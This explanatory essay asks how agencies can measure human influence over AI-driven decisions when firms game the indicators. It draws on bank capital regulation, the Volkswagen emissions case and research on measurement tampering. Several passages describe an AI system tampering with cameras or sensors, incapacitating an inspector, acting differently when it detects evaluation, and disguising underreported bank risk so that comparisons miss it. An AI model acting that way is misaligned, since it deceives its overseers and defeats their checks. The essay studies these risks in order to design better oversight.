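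Claims about formal power are the easiest to check. In the lending committee with two AI members out of five, anyone can see that the three human members can still decide alone, however capable the AI systems are. It is harder to check whether the three ever see the options they would have wanted. A rival AI system could help by naming a good option the committee never saw, since people can judge an omission much more easily than they can find one. But if the rival named none, that wouldn't show that the options were chosen fairly.

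The agency can directly test practical claims, such as a firm's claim that its staff can reverse any decision its AI systems make. After the firm has filed its report, the agency picks 20 decisions at random and asks the staff to reverse them. If the claim is false for half of the decisions, the firm has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If it is false for a tenth of them, the chance is 12 per cent, and if it is false for one in a hundred, 82 per cent. Freivalds' test catches rare errors far more reliably because each round combines all million entries, so a single wrong entry has a 50 per cent chance of showing up. Nobody knows how to combine a firm's decisions in this way, so the agency has to sample the important ones more heavily, which requires knowing which those are.

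Claims about a whole society are the hardest to check. An agency can reverse a few decisions in one firm, but it can't rerun a country's last decade with citizens who wanted something else.

There is also no independent standard for whether people's wants are their own. Debate and prover-estimator debate both take a person's final judgment as correct. If years of contact with AI systems have changed what that person considers acceptable, they can approve an arrangement they would once have rejected, even when the debaters follow every rule.

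## Does adding more indicators help?

Adding indicators helps if the new ones cover something the old ones miss, or if faking them takes separate work. Ten indicators that a firm can satisfy with the same trick are little better than one. People who favour a wide set hope that an optimizer able to game any single measure will be unable to game all of them at once. Bank regulators require several capital ratios at once for a similar reason. A wide set can still fail if it leaves something important unmeasured, or if all the indicators fail at the same time.

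### Rewarding only what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills being tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating.

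Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job done with none is worthless. The builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours for fixed pay and doesn't mind how those hours are divided.

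Suppose that number is ten hours a day, and the value of the work is the hours spent on detail multiplied by the hours spent on speed. With fixed pay, the owner can ask for five hours of each, which gives a value of 25. If the owner adds a bonus for speed, however small, every hour spent on detail costs the builder money, so the builder spends no time on it. Even if the bonus is large enough to produce a 14-hour day, the value is 14 × 0 = 0, so the best contract has no bonus.

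More generally, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. A second, more precise measure of speed would not help the owner, but a measure of quality would. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that pay by the piece often monitor quality carefully too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes describes a similar loss, but the multitask model adds rewarding the measured part less as a remedy when nobody can measure what is missing.

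This remedy assumes that the tasks compete for effort and that the worker will do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. The first assumption may not hold if writing down reasons for a decision also helps staff understand it, because rewarding the written reasons can then improve both. The second is plausible for a conscientious civil servant, but a firm that loses money by keeping people in charge has little reason to keep them there unless somebody rewards or penalises it. Removing the penalties might then let human influence fall faster, although the indicators would at least show the fall.

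Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that employers should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger rewards for the first. A regulator could similarly attach penalties to indicators that are easy to verify, such as whether a committee's human members can outvote its AI systems, and collect the rest only for information.

### What ten checks are worth

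Suppose a firm is subject to ten checks for gaming, each of which misses half of all cases. If their misses are independent, the probability that all ten miss a given case is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. But suppose all ten rely on the firm's own record of who decided what, and the firm convincingly falsifies this record half the time. Each convincing falsification then passes all ten checks, so together they still miss half of all cases, as many as one check would alone.

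Even a small chance of shared failure matters more than the number of checks. In the table below, each check still misses half of all cases, but in some of them a single doctored record defeats all ten:

| Cases in which one record defeats every check (%) | Cases that all ten checks miss (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 |

In the second row, a thousand more checks of the same record would not bring the miss rate below 1 per cent, but one check that doesn't use the record would halve it, even if that check were no better than the others. Extra checks also produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest firms, ten independent checks will flag 40 per cent of them at least once.

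Panels of AI judges show how far real checks can be from independent. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 differently configured judges, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.8. Using models from different families helped somewhat, since the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven families were worth about two, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

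The problem may grow as AI improves, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Combining models still helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of how AI systems build and test software, describes an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another experiment in the review, combining models improved reliability less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent.

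Comparing the indicators with each other cannot reveal an error that they all share. If ten indicators each put a firm's human influence at 80 out of 100, the true level may be 80, or it may be 50 with every indicator 30 points too high. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this limit in general for panels of AI judges. To detect a shared error, the measurer needs outside evidence, preferably from a different mechanism.

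Afrin and Shihab also calculate how much an optimizer can gain by searching for the option with the highest average score. If errors have light tails and a firm tries 1,000 arrangements, the expected overstatement is at most 3.7 standard deviations with one indicator and 1.2 with ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.36, ten indicators reduce the limit only to 2.4, and infinitely many to 2.2.

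### The diamond in the vault

A capable optimizer can also make separate indicators fail together. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief and another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a fake in its place, but the two videos could look the same.

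The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but don't want to rely on it. More sensors give a stronger optimizer more to tamper with, and a wide enough search may find a plan that fools them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it. Sending a person to look has the same problem, because in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

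Christiano and colleagues would rather get the system to reveal what it knows. To predict the video correctly, it must in some sense have represented the tampering. Developers could train it to answer questions in simple cases where people know the truth. In those cases, the answer people would believe is also the one the system's own predictions support, so it might learn to give the believable answer even when the two differ. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training feedback based only on a system's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct. The theorem doesn't show that such training usually fails.

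In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether researchers could detect tampering in practice. In one of their four sets of examples, short programs add and remove objects from a simulated vault. The three measurements are the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and a printed list of the contents. In one tampered example, a robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and other code fakes the shine and the list. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to extract from it whether the diamond was really there. They gave it no labelled examples of tampering.

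In the simulated vault, four techniques performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true answers. Another dataset consisted of stories in which an AI system either earns a profit or deceives an auditor, who visits the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions. The best technique helped there but was far from perfect. No technique clearly beat the simplest methods at telling correct programs from faulty ones that passed their tests.

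Roger and colleagues suggest that detection might work because an AI system that hacks only one of two cameras leaves footage that doesn't match. Their most promising technique learned from such contradictions. This is a better reason to have many indicators than being able to average them, because each new indicator is another that an incomplete fake might fail to match. For example, a firm might report that managers reviewed every AI recommendation, while login records show that none of them was at work. But the researchers created the tampering by hand, and nothing in the experiments was trying to evade detection, whereas real optimizers would learn to avoid the contradictions that got others caught.

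### How a small team caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen knew far more about its diesel engines than any outside tester did. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, illegal devices made the emission controls work during official tests and disabled them in real driving. Repeating the laboratory test would have given regulators the same false result.

In 2013 the organisation was trying to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean on the road. It hired a team at West Virginia University to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 in the United States. Team members Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) report that they proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received about $69,387.

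The team put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on set routes in California. One car also covered nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. Two of the three cars also went through tests in the California regulator's laboratory. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that on the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other 5 to 20 times. The results appeared in 2014, and the regulators then investigated.

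The team succeeded without understanding the software, because it measured the exhaust in conditions for which Volkswagen had not prepared a false result. The team also chose its test after the cars were on sale. To pass the road test, Volkswagen would have had to make the emission controls work on the road, which was the purpose of the limit. The method worked on other manufacturers' cars too. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars* (Besch, Chalagalla and Carder) reports that 2015 Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in urban and rural driving, and that the Ram 1500 pickup reached about 25 times the limit on the highway.

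The case is encouraging, but the team had advantages that people measuring human influence may lack. Nitrogen oxide emissions are a physical quantity with a legal limit, while no instrument can measure how much a firm's staff decide. The team also wrote in its slides, published by West Virginia University (2019), that serendipity "played a major role". A carmaker that expected road tests could try to write software that recognises them.

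### What makes indicators independent

Whether indicators are independent depends mainly on who controls the evidence behind them. A firm that keeps its own board minutes and approval logs and runs its own staff survey can alter all three together, even though they look like separate indicators. Letters to its customers and a cloud provider's records of when its AI systems ran are harder for the firm to change. Both offer less protection against a state, which may be able to give orders to the firm, the provider and the statistical agency. An agency therefore has to judge whether indicators are independent with a particular optimizer in mind, and judge again as that optimizer becomes more capable.

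The discussion of *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a response to the vault problem, suggests that an extra sensor works best when faking it takes entirely separate work from faking the others. It also helps if the optimizer gains nothing from a good reading, because an AI system then has no reason to fake the sensor if doing so uses any resources it could spend on its own goals. An outsider such as a thief might still want to fool every sensor. Similarly, a firm has little reason to fake an indicator that carries no penalty, but a government might do so to reassure voters. Hiding a sensor offers weaker protection. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center, points out that an AI system might find the sensor or infer its location from people's past actions.

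### Replacing indicators over time

Even independent indicators need replacing as optimizers learn to game them. Suppose an agency uses ten indicators and replaces the oldest two each year, and firms take four years to learn to game a new one. Each indicator is used for five years and is sound for the first four, so about eight of the ten are sound at any time. The number of sound indicators equals the number replaced per year multiplied by the years it takes to game one. If AI shortens those four years to six months, only one of the ten is sound, and the agency would have to replace 16 a year to get back to eight.

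The agency could run out of different ways to measure human influence long before that. A new formula applied to the same records isn't a replacement if firms can game it in the same way. To keep the long-term trend comparable, the agency also has to run each new indicator alongside the old one for a while, starting before firms learn to game the old one. Otherwise it will calibrate the new indicator to a false reading.

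## What happened when banks calculated their own risk for the regulator?

Banks reported less risk when their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. The clearest evidence comes from Germany, where researchers compared what different banks reported about the same borrower in the same year. The banks knew far more about their loans than the regulator did, much as firms know more about their own decision-making than a statistical agency does. But loan risk is easier to check than human influence, because borrowers eventually repay or default.

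### Why a €100 loan needs €8

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses first. If a bank finances €100 of loans with €92 of deposits and €8 of capital, it can lose €8 before its depositors are at risk. Owners often prefer to hold less capital, because deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue shift part of the cost of failure onto others. Regulators therefore require a minimum amount of capital.

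Basel I, an international agreement of 1988, set the minimum capital ratio at 8 per cent. The ratio is

capital / (sum of each asset × its risk weight)

A €100 loan with a risk weight of 100 per cent therefore needs €8 of capital, and one with a weight of 20 per cent needs €1.60. Regulators set the weights. There were only five, and company loans normally had a weight of 100 per cent. A bank could improve its ratio by raising capital or by moving into assets with lower weights, but moving into those assets made the bank safer only if they really were less risky.

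### Arbitrage under Basel I

Regulatory arbitrage means reducing the capital a rule requires without a matching reduction in risk. A 1999 working paper from the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision, the body behind the agreement, describes several forms. The oldest is cherry-picking. Loans to a solid company and a shaky one both required €8 of capital per €100, but the shaky company paid more interest, so a bank could raise its profits without changing its capital ratio by lending to riskier companies. Banks could also take advantage of cut-offs based on loan length. For banks in one group of countries, shortening an interbank loan from 13 months to 11 cut its risk weight from 100 to 20 per cent. Lending to those countries was more concentrated in short-term loans than lending to equally creditworthy countries where the cut-off didn't apply.

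Securitization was a more powerful method. Suppose a bank sells €100 of good loans to a separate company, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. To reassure the investors, the bank promises to cover the first €3 of losses. If such loans almost never lose more than 3 per cent, the bank still carries nearly all the risk. But the rules required capital only for the promise, euro for euro, so the requirement fell from €8 (8 per cent of the loans) to €3. If the separate company made the loans itself, the bank needed capital of only 8 per cent of the €3, or 24 cents.

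Federal Reserve staff estimated that by March 1998 the ten largest US banking groups had more than $200 billion of such securities outstanding, excluding those based on mortgages. Banks also securitized loans for other reasons, such as cheaper funding, so this total is only a rough guide to the scale of arbitrage.

### Why regulators turned to the banks' own models

Basel I's categories were too broad, so regulators made them finer. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks calculate risk weights with their own models once a supervisor had approved the models. In *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, Haldane (2013), then a senior official at the Bank of England, compares this to letting banks mark their own exams. He also describes the reasoning behind it. If required capital followed the banks' own view of risk, they would have less to gain from arbitrage, and slightly lower requirements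 would reward them for improving their risk management. The number of risk weights for a large bank rose from five to hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions.

The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within the next year. A formula converts this probability into a risk weight. With standard values for everything else, a default probability of 0.38 per cent gives a weight of about 65 per cent, so an unsecured €100 loan needs €5.19 of capital instead of €8. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated default probability saves the most capital.

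### The same borrower, in the same year

*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies how this worked in Germany, which introduced the new rules in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45, mostly very large ones, chose to use their own models. They could not switch all their loans at once because supervisors had to approve the models for each portfolio, such as loans to small businesses, and the process could take up to five years. In the meantime, the banks also reported default probabilities for portfolios still awaiting approval, but these estimates did not affect required capital.

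A company might therefore have one loan in a portfolio that had switched and another, from a different bank, in a portfolio that had not. Both banks were estimating the probability that the company would default, whatever the terms of each loan. Behn and his co-authors found that the reported probability was 22 to 29 per cent lower where the bank's capital requirement depended on it. The 22 per cent figure comes from a comparison that also allows for differences between banks in each year, so general optimism at some banks can't explain it.

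Removing this gap would raise the reported default probability of a typical loan from 0.38 per cent to between 0.49 and 0.54 per cent. Required capital per €100 would rise from €5.19 to between €5.85 and €6.09, an increase of roughly 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

The averages for all loans from these 45 banks between 2008 and 2012 show that the estimates also got the order wrong:

| | Estimate sets capital (%) | Estimate does not set capital (%) |
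|---|---|---|
| Reported default probability | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Actual default rate | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Interest rate | 8.8 | 7.9 |

Someone who relied on the reported probabilities would have concluded that the first group of loans was safer, when it was riskier.

Behn and colleagues also calculated how much capital the banks would have needed if the formula had used actual default rates. For the unsecured part of the loans under the new approach, the requirement would have risen by 76 per cent, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. About €24 billion of the €34.7 billion increase came from the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk. Banks had estimated an average default probability of 0.06 per cent for these loans, but 0.53 per cent defaulted.

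Honest mistakes could explain part of that gap but not all of it. Sorting loans by reported risk puts many of the worst underestimates in the safest group, but honest mistakes should also have made the riskiest group look riskier than it was. Instead, defaults in the riskiest group exceeded the estimates by about a fifth. The recession is also only a partial explanation, since the estimates were too low in every year, including the recovery. The 76 per cent is therefore best read as the shortfall from all causes. The comparison of loans to the same borrower is better evidence of the rule's own effect, although the figure for a typical loan understates the effect on the safest loans.

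### The interest rates told a different story

The banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer. On loans to the same company in the same year, the interest rate was one to two percentage points higher when the bank's reported probability of default determined how much capital it had to hold. Supervisors did not see these rates, and a bank that set them too low would lose money, so it had good reason to base them on its real view of the risk. The interest rates, which nobody used for control, stayed informative about risk while the reported probabilities became less reliable.

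This evidence is weaker than the evidence on default probabilities. The credit register doesn't record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment schedules and companies' total interest payments. They could do this for only a small share of the loans, and the comparison within the same company uses 1,677 observations. Rates also depend on more than the risk of default. Still, final losses support the same conclusion. They were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher in the portfolios that had switched.

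If regulators began to base capital requirements on interest rates, the rates would probably become less informative too. A bank could charge a lower rate and make up the difference in fees.

### Was it deliberate?

Behn and colleagues found that the underestimation was worse for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The difference was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. Loans whose estimates did not affect capital showed no such change. The study found no sign that banks rewrote their existing estimates, and it does not accuse them of fraud. When a loan to an existing customer moved to the new approach, the customer's estimated default probability did not change significantly. A sudden drop would have attracted the supervisor's attention. One possible mechanism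 is that banks left out unfavourable information that only they had, such as doubts about a company's managers.

The underestimation of risk was concentrated in new loans, and supervisors required at least three years of prior use before they approved a model. These facts fit poorly with one of several other possible explanations, that banks put forward the portfolios with the most optimistic models first. The approved models also predicted slightly better which borrowers would default, even though they underestimated the overall level of risk.

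Reported risk could also have been too low because of a winner's curse, even if every bank was honest. When several banks compete for a customer, the one whose model is most optimistic may offer the best terms and win the loan. The researchers can't rule this out, but a bank that really thought a borrower was unusually safe should have charged less, and the rates were higher. Those higher rates could instead have been compensation for loans that tend to default together in bad times. But such loans should then have done better than others in good times, and these defaulted more often in both good and bad times.

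One version of the new approach let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. Under that version, risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher, although the sample was too small for a firm statistical conclusion. One would expect the opposite if the models had failed because supervisors made banks stick to them too rigidly.

The strongest evidence of a motive is that banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. For the same company in the same year, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities, as did banks that relied more on lending for their income. The largest of the 45 banks underreported less on this measure, which fits the pattern less well.

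It is unclear from the study whether supervisors were naive or too close to the banks. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time, while the researchers could examine all the loans together. The banks that used their own models expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others, so competition helped banks that underreported their risk to grow.

### The United States and the trading desks

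Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern among 15 large banks that shared loans in the United States. Each bank reported its own default probability for the same loan, and banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by about a third. The link between capital and reported risk was weaker for publicly listed borrowers, about whom outsiders know more.

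The low-capital banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. This matters more than the estimates being low, because a regulator can correct a known bias but can't recover information the bank left out.

Banks also estimate their trading risk. They report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 times a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, examined large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Losses exceeded the reported level an average of 0.54 times a quarter, which is below the expected rate, but the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more of these breaches in the next quarter.

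Poor models could have produced some of these breaches, so Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the fifth breach within a year, which brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital charge. Banks just below that threshold have a strong reason to avoid another breach, while those just above it already face much of the penalty. Banks just above it had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as those just below, although there is no obvious reason for model quality to change sharply there. The link between low equity and underreporting was also stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most needed accurate figures.

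Haldane reports that the average risk weight at 17 large international banks fell from over 70 per cent in 1993 to below 40 per cent in 2011. The financial crisis makes it hard to believe that their assets had become safer, and their leverage (total assets relative to equity) had been rising before the crisis. Much of the fall in risk weights came before Basel II, so the banks' own models can't fully explain it.

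### What would change with an AI system

The banks could underreport their risk because they had better information than the regulator, and they didn't need to be more intelligent. Researchers could still detect the underreporting because they could see which borrowers defaulted and because some of the banks' estimates had no effect on how much capital they had to hold.

Human influence has no equivalent of a loan default, but an agency could copy the staggered introduction. Suppose it penalises low human participation in one industry a few years before another, and firms from the two industries run joint ventures. Both partners in each venture estimate what share of its decisions people make. If the partners facing the penalty regularly give higher figures, the agency learns roughly how much the penalty inflates them, even if it never learns the true share. It would also need to act quickly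 on what it found. The German rules took effect in 2007, but the first version of the study by Behn and his co-authors didn't appear until 2014.

An AI system could make such comparisons less useful by anticipating them. The German banks left a visible difference between the estimates that set capital and those that didn't. A system managing a bank's reports could lower both by the same proportion and move interest into fees so that the rates matched the reported risk, though defaults would be harder to disguise. It could also check every loan at once to find where a small change in the estimate would save the most capital.

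The effect of an incentive is easier to isolate in an AI system than in a bank, though. A developer can give identical copies of the system the same company's accounts and tell only half of them that a high default probability will require the bank to hold more capital. Any systematic difference between the two sets of answers must come from the incentive, with no need to adjust for different banks, borrowers or years. The test could still mislead if the copies recognize that they are being evaluated and answer differently as a result.

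## Are simple rules harder to game than complex ones?

Compliance with simple rules is usually harder to misreport than compliance with complex ones, but an optimizer can often satisfy simple rules by changing something they don't measure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the ratio of a large bank's capital to its total assets predicted failure better than the official ratio, which adjusted for risk. When US regulators later set a stricter minimum for the simple ratio, the banks it covered bought riskier securities.

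### Capital without risk weights

The leverage ratio is

capital / total assets

A bank with $4 of capital and $100 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4 per cent, whether it holds government bonds or loans to struggling shops. The risk-weighted ratio divides the same capital by a total in which safe assets count for less, so somebody has to judge how safe each asset is. Newer versions of the leverage ratio also count some commitments that don't appear on the balance sheet, such as undrawn credit lines.

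In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue that regulators should rely more on the simple ratio. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations of flight. Haldane and Madouros think regulators need similar rules of thumb in an uncertain world. Banks' credit models contain thousands of estimates but typically rest on only 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle from crisis to crisis.

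### Why ignoring information can help

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain the advantage of simple rules with a standard formula from statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes on average, and simple methods tend to have more of it because they ignore information. Variance is how much a method's answer changes from one sample of data to another, and complex methods tend to have more of it because they fit chance patterns in each sample. With little data, a complex method's extra variance can add more error than its lower bias removes.

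Suppose 10 per cent of a certain kind of loan defaults in one year out of 20, at random, and none defaults in the other years. The true average is 0.5 per cent a year. A bank that averages the last five years will see no defaults 77 per cent of the time and conclude that the loans are safe. The rest of the time it will estimate at least 2 per cent, four times the true average. A fixed capital charge never matches the risk exactly, but it doesn't fall to zero during the quiet years before a crisis.

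Aikman and his co-authors simulated this problem with corporate default rates from 1920 to 2011. They compared fixed risk weights with a version of the Basel II formula that used default rates from the previous five years. The formula should leave a bank short of capital once in a thousand years, but in the simulation it did so about once in a hundred years, while the fixed weights never did. The fixed weights also required more capital, which explains part of the difference, but they still did better after the researchers scaled them down to require the same amount on average. The formula did better for the riskiest loans, because the fixed weights were far too low for them.

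More computing power doesn't solve this problem, because a regulator with a far better AI system would still have only one financial history to learn from. In an experiment by Haldane and Madouros, investors forecasting the ups and downs of an imaginary share price needed more than 400 years of daily prices before estimates of the true formula beat a much simpler one.

This argument supports simple rules when the measurer is ignorant, but not necessarily when somebody is gaming the rules. Aikman and colleagues deliberately left out the possibility that banks might pick estimates that lower their capital requirements, although banks did underreport risk when their own models set the requirement.

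### Which ratio predicted failure?

Haldane and Madouros examined about 100 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. These banks' leverage ratios had been on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted ratios had not been significantly different.

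Aikman and his co-authors extended this work to 116 large banks, 42 of which failed. A rule that flagged every bank with a leverage ratio below 4.15 per cent would have caught 74 per cent of the failures and wrongly flagged 35 per cent of the survivors, a gap of 39 percentage points. The best cut-off for the risk-weighted ratio gave a gap of only about 22 points. The leverage rule would have caught the Swiss bank UBS, whose ratio was 1.7 per cent, but missed the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6 per cent and particularly large exposures to risky mortgages.

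These results are weaker evidence about complexity than they seem. Aikman and colleagues point out that banks still reported their 2006 ratios under Basel I, which had only a few categories of risk. The leverage ratio therefore outperformed a fairly simple measure, and the comparison can't show how the elaborate models of Basel II would have done.

The result reverses for smaller banks. Among the 8,500 US banks that Haldane and Madouros examined, most of them small and regional, the risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted the 442 failures and the leverage ratio did not. Yang (2016), in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 US failures between 2008 and 2012 and separated the largest tenth of banks from the rest. For the largest tenth, adding the risk-weighted ratio to a model that already contained the leverage ratio barely improved its predictions. For the rest, the leverage ratio added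 nothing. Most of Yang's large banks are not giants, though, because the government rescued the giants, and hardly any of the 100 largest US banks failed.

In an American Banker article, The Clearing House, a banking industry group, described an industry comparison that favours risk weights. It covered 8,000 US banks, about 400 of which failed between 2007 and 2011. Banks with higher risk-weighted ratios were less likely to fail, but those with higher leverage ratios were more likely to. About a third of the failed banks had entered the crisis with leverage ratios above 10 per cent.

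It would be odd if more capital made banks fail, and the result doesn't show that it does. Dividing a bank's leverage ratio by its risk-weighted ratio gives its average risk weight:

(capital / total assets) / (capital / risk-weighted assets) = risk-weighted assets / total assets

If two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold riskier assets. The Clearing House gives essentially this explanation itself. Its sample also consists mostly of small banks, so its result agrees with the other US evidence:

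| Comparison | Banks | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Haldane and Madouros, large banks worldwide | about 100 | Leverage ratio |
| Aikman and colleagues, large banks worldwide | 116 | Leverage ratio |
| Yang, largest tenth of US banks | 710 | Leverage ratio |
| Yang, other US banks | 6,976 | Risk-weighted ratio |
| Haldane and Madouros, US banks | 8,500 | Risk-weighted ratio |
| The Clearing House, US banks | 8,000 | Risk-weighted ratio |

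The six comparisons in the table are not fully independent, because the first two come from the same line of research and the last four cover many of the same banks.

### Was it simple, or just not a target?

The economist John Kay explains the leverage ratio's success differently. In most countries the risk-weighted ratio was a regulatory target before the crisis and the leverage ratio was not, so Goodhart's law had made only the risk-weighted ratio less reliable. On this view, the leverage ratio would lose its advantage as soon as regulators relied on it.

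Kay's own example of Goodhart's law is a very simple rule that appears to have been gamed. Britain's National Health Service set ambulance services a target for the share of emergency calls they reached within eight minutes. The services largely met the target, but a suspiciously large number of recorded times fell between seven and a half and eight minutes. Staff may have altered the records or favoured calls they could reach just in time.

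North America provides a rough test, because regulators there already set a minimum leverage ratio before the crisis. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) compared ratios at large banks around the world. They reported that the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor in North America and the leverage ratio was better elsewhere. Kay would expect this result, but they note that differences in risk between regions could also explain it. Because North American regulators targeted both ratios, Goodhart's law can explain why the leverage ratio did worse there but not why the risk-weighted ratio did better.

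Yang's findings fit Kay's explanation less well. US banks had faced a leverage requirement since 1981, yet the leverage ratio was still the better predictor among the largest tenth of banks. The requirement may have put little pressure on banks, since most had more capital than they needed to meet it. But if so, the requirement is also less likely to have caused the North American pattern. A better test needs a new leverage rule strict enough to affect how banks behave.

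### How a bank can game a leverage rule

Suppose a bank has $50 of loans with a risk weight of 100 per cent and $50 of government bonds with a weight of zero. It has $4 of capital, so its leverage ratio is 4 per cent and its risk-weighted ratio is 8 per cent, the minimum allowed. A new rule then requires a leverage ratio of 5 per cent. The bank raises $1 of capital and uses it to repay debt, which also lifts its risk-weighted ratio to 10 per cent.

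The bank now has more capital than the risk-weighted rule requires. It can sell $12.50 of government bonds that yield 2 per cent and buy corporate bonds that yield 4 per cent and have a weight of 100 per cent. This earns an extra 25 cents a year and leaves the leverage ratio unchanged:

| Stage | Capital ($) | Risky assets ($) | Leverage ratio (%) | Risk-weighted ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
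| Before the new rule | 4 | 50 | 4 | 8 |
| After raising capital | 5 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| After buying corporate bonds | 5 | 62.50 | 5 | 8 |
| If it replaced all its government bonds | 5 | 100 | 5 | 5 |

If the government bonds never lose value, the last column also shows what percentage of the risky assets the bank can lose before its capital is gone. The extra dollar raised this from 8 to 10 per cent, and the switch to corporate bonds brought it back to 8. The leverage rule would allow the bank to move to the last row, where it is more fragile than before the reform, but the risk-weighted rule prevents this.

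US regulators had already seen this problem with the leverage limits they introduced in 1981. In 1987 Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained that the limits had encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe assets. That concern helped lead to the risk weights of Basel I. After the financial crisis, doubts about risk weights led regulators back to leverage limits.

Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, studied how banks responded to the supplementary leverage ratio, which regulators finalized in 2014. The rule applied to the 15 largest US banks in the study. The next 18 by size, which otherwise faced similar regulation, were the comparison group. Confidential filings showed every security that each bank held.

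After 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Higher yields generally mean higher risk. The banks closest to the new limit also increased their holdings of high-yield securities by about 8 per cent relative to that group, so they were buying riskier securities as well as selling safe ones. Loans showed no such shift. Liberty Street Economics' *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (2020) suggests that a bank can add risk more cheaply and predictably by buying securities than by finding new borrowers.

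The shift began when banks learned how strict the rule would be, more than three years before they had to comply, and there was no further shift at the deadline. A comparison of banks just before and after the deadline would have shown no gaming. An agency that announces a new indicator of human influence should therefore start collecting data before the announcement.

Overall, the banks did not clearly become riskier. The price of insurance against their default rose relative to the comparison group, but a measure based on their accounts did not change significantly, and share prices became less volatile at the banks closest to the limit. Choi and his co-authors think this is because these banks also raised their capital, by about 1.26 percentage points of total assets. The rule was meant to make default less likely by reducing leverage. It did reduce leverage, but they saw no clear fall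 in the risk of default.

This supports Kay's claim that a simple measure loses information once it becomes a target. A rise in a bank's leverage ratio from 4 to 5 per cent was a better sign when no rule required it. But the ratio was still accurate, because the capital was real and the banks had to raise it.

### Two ratios and a floor
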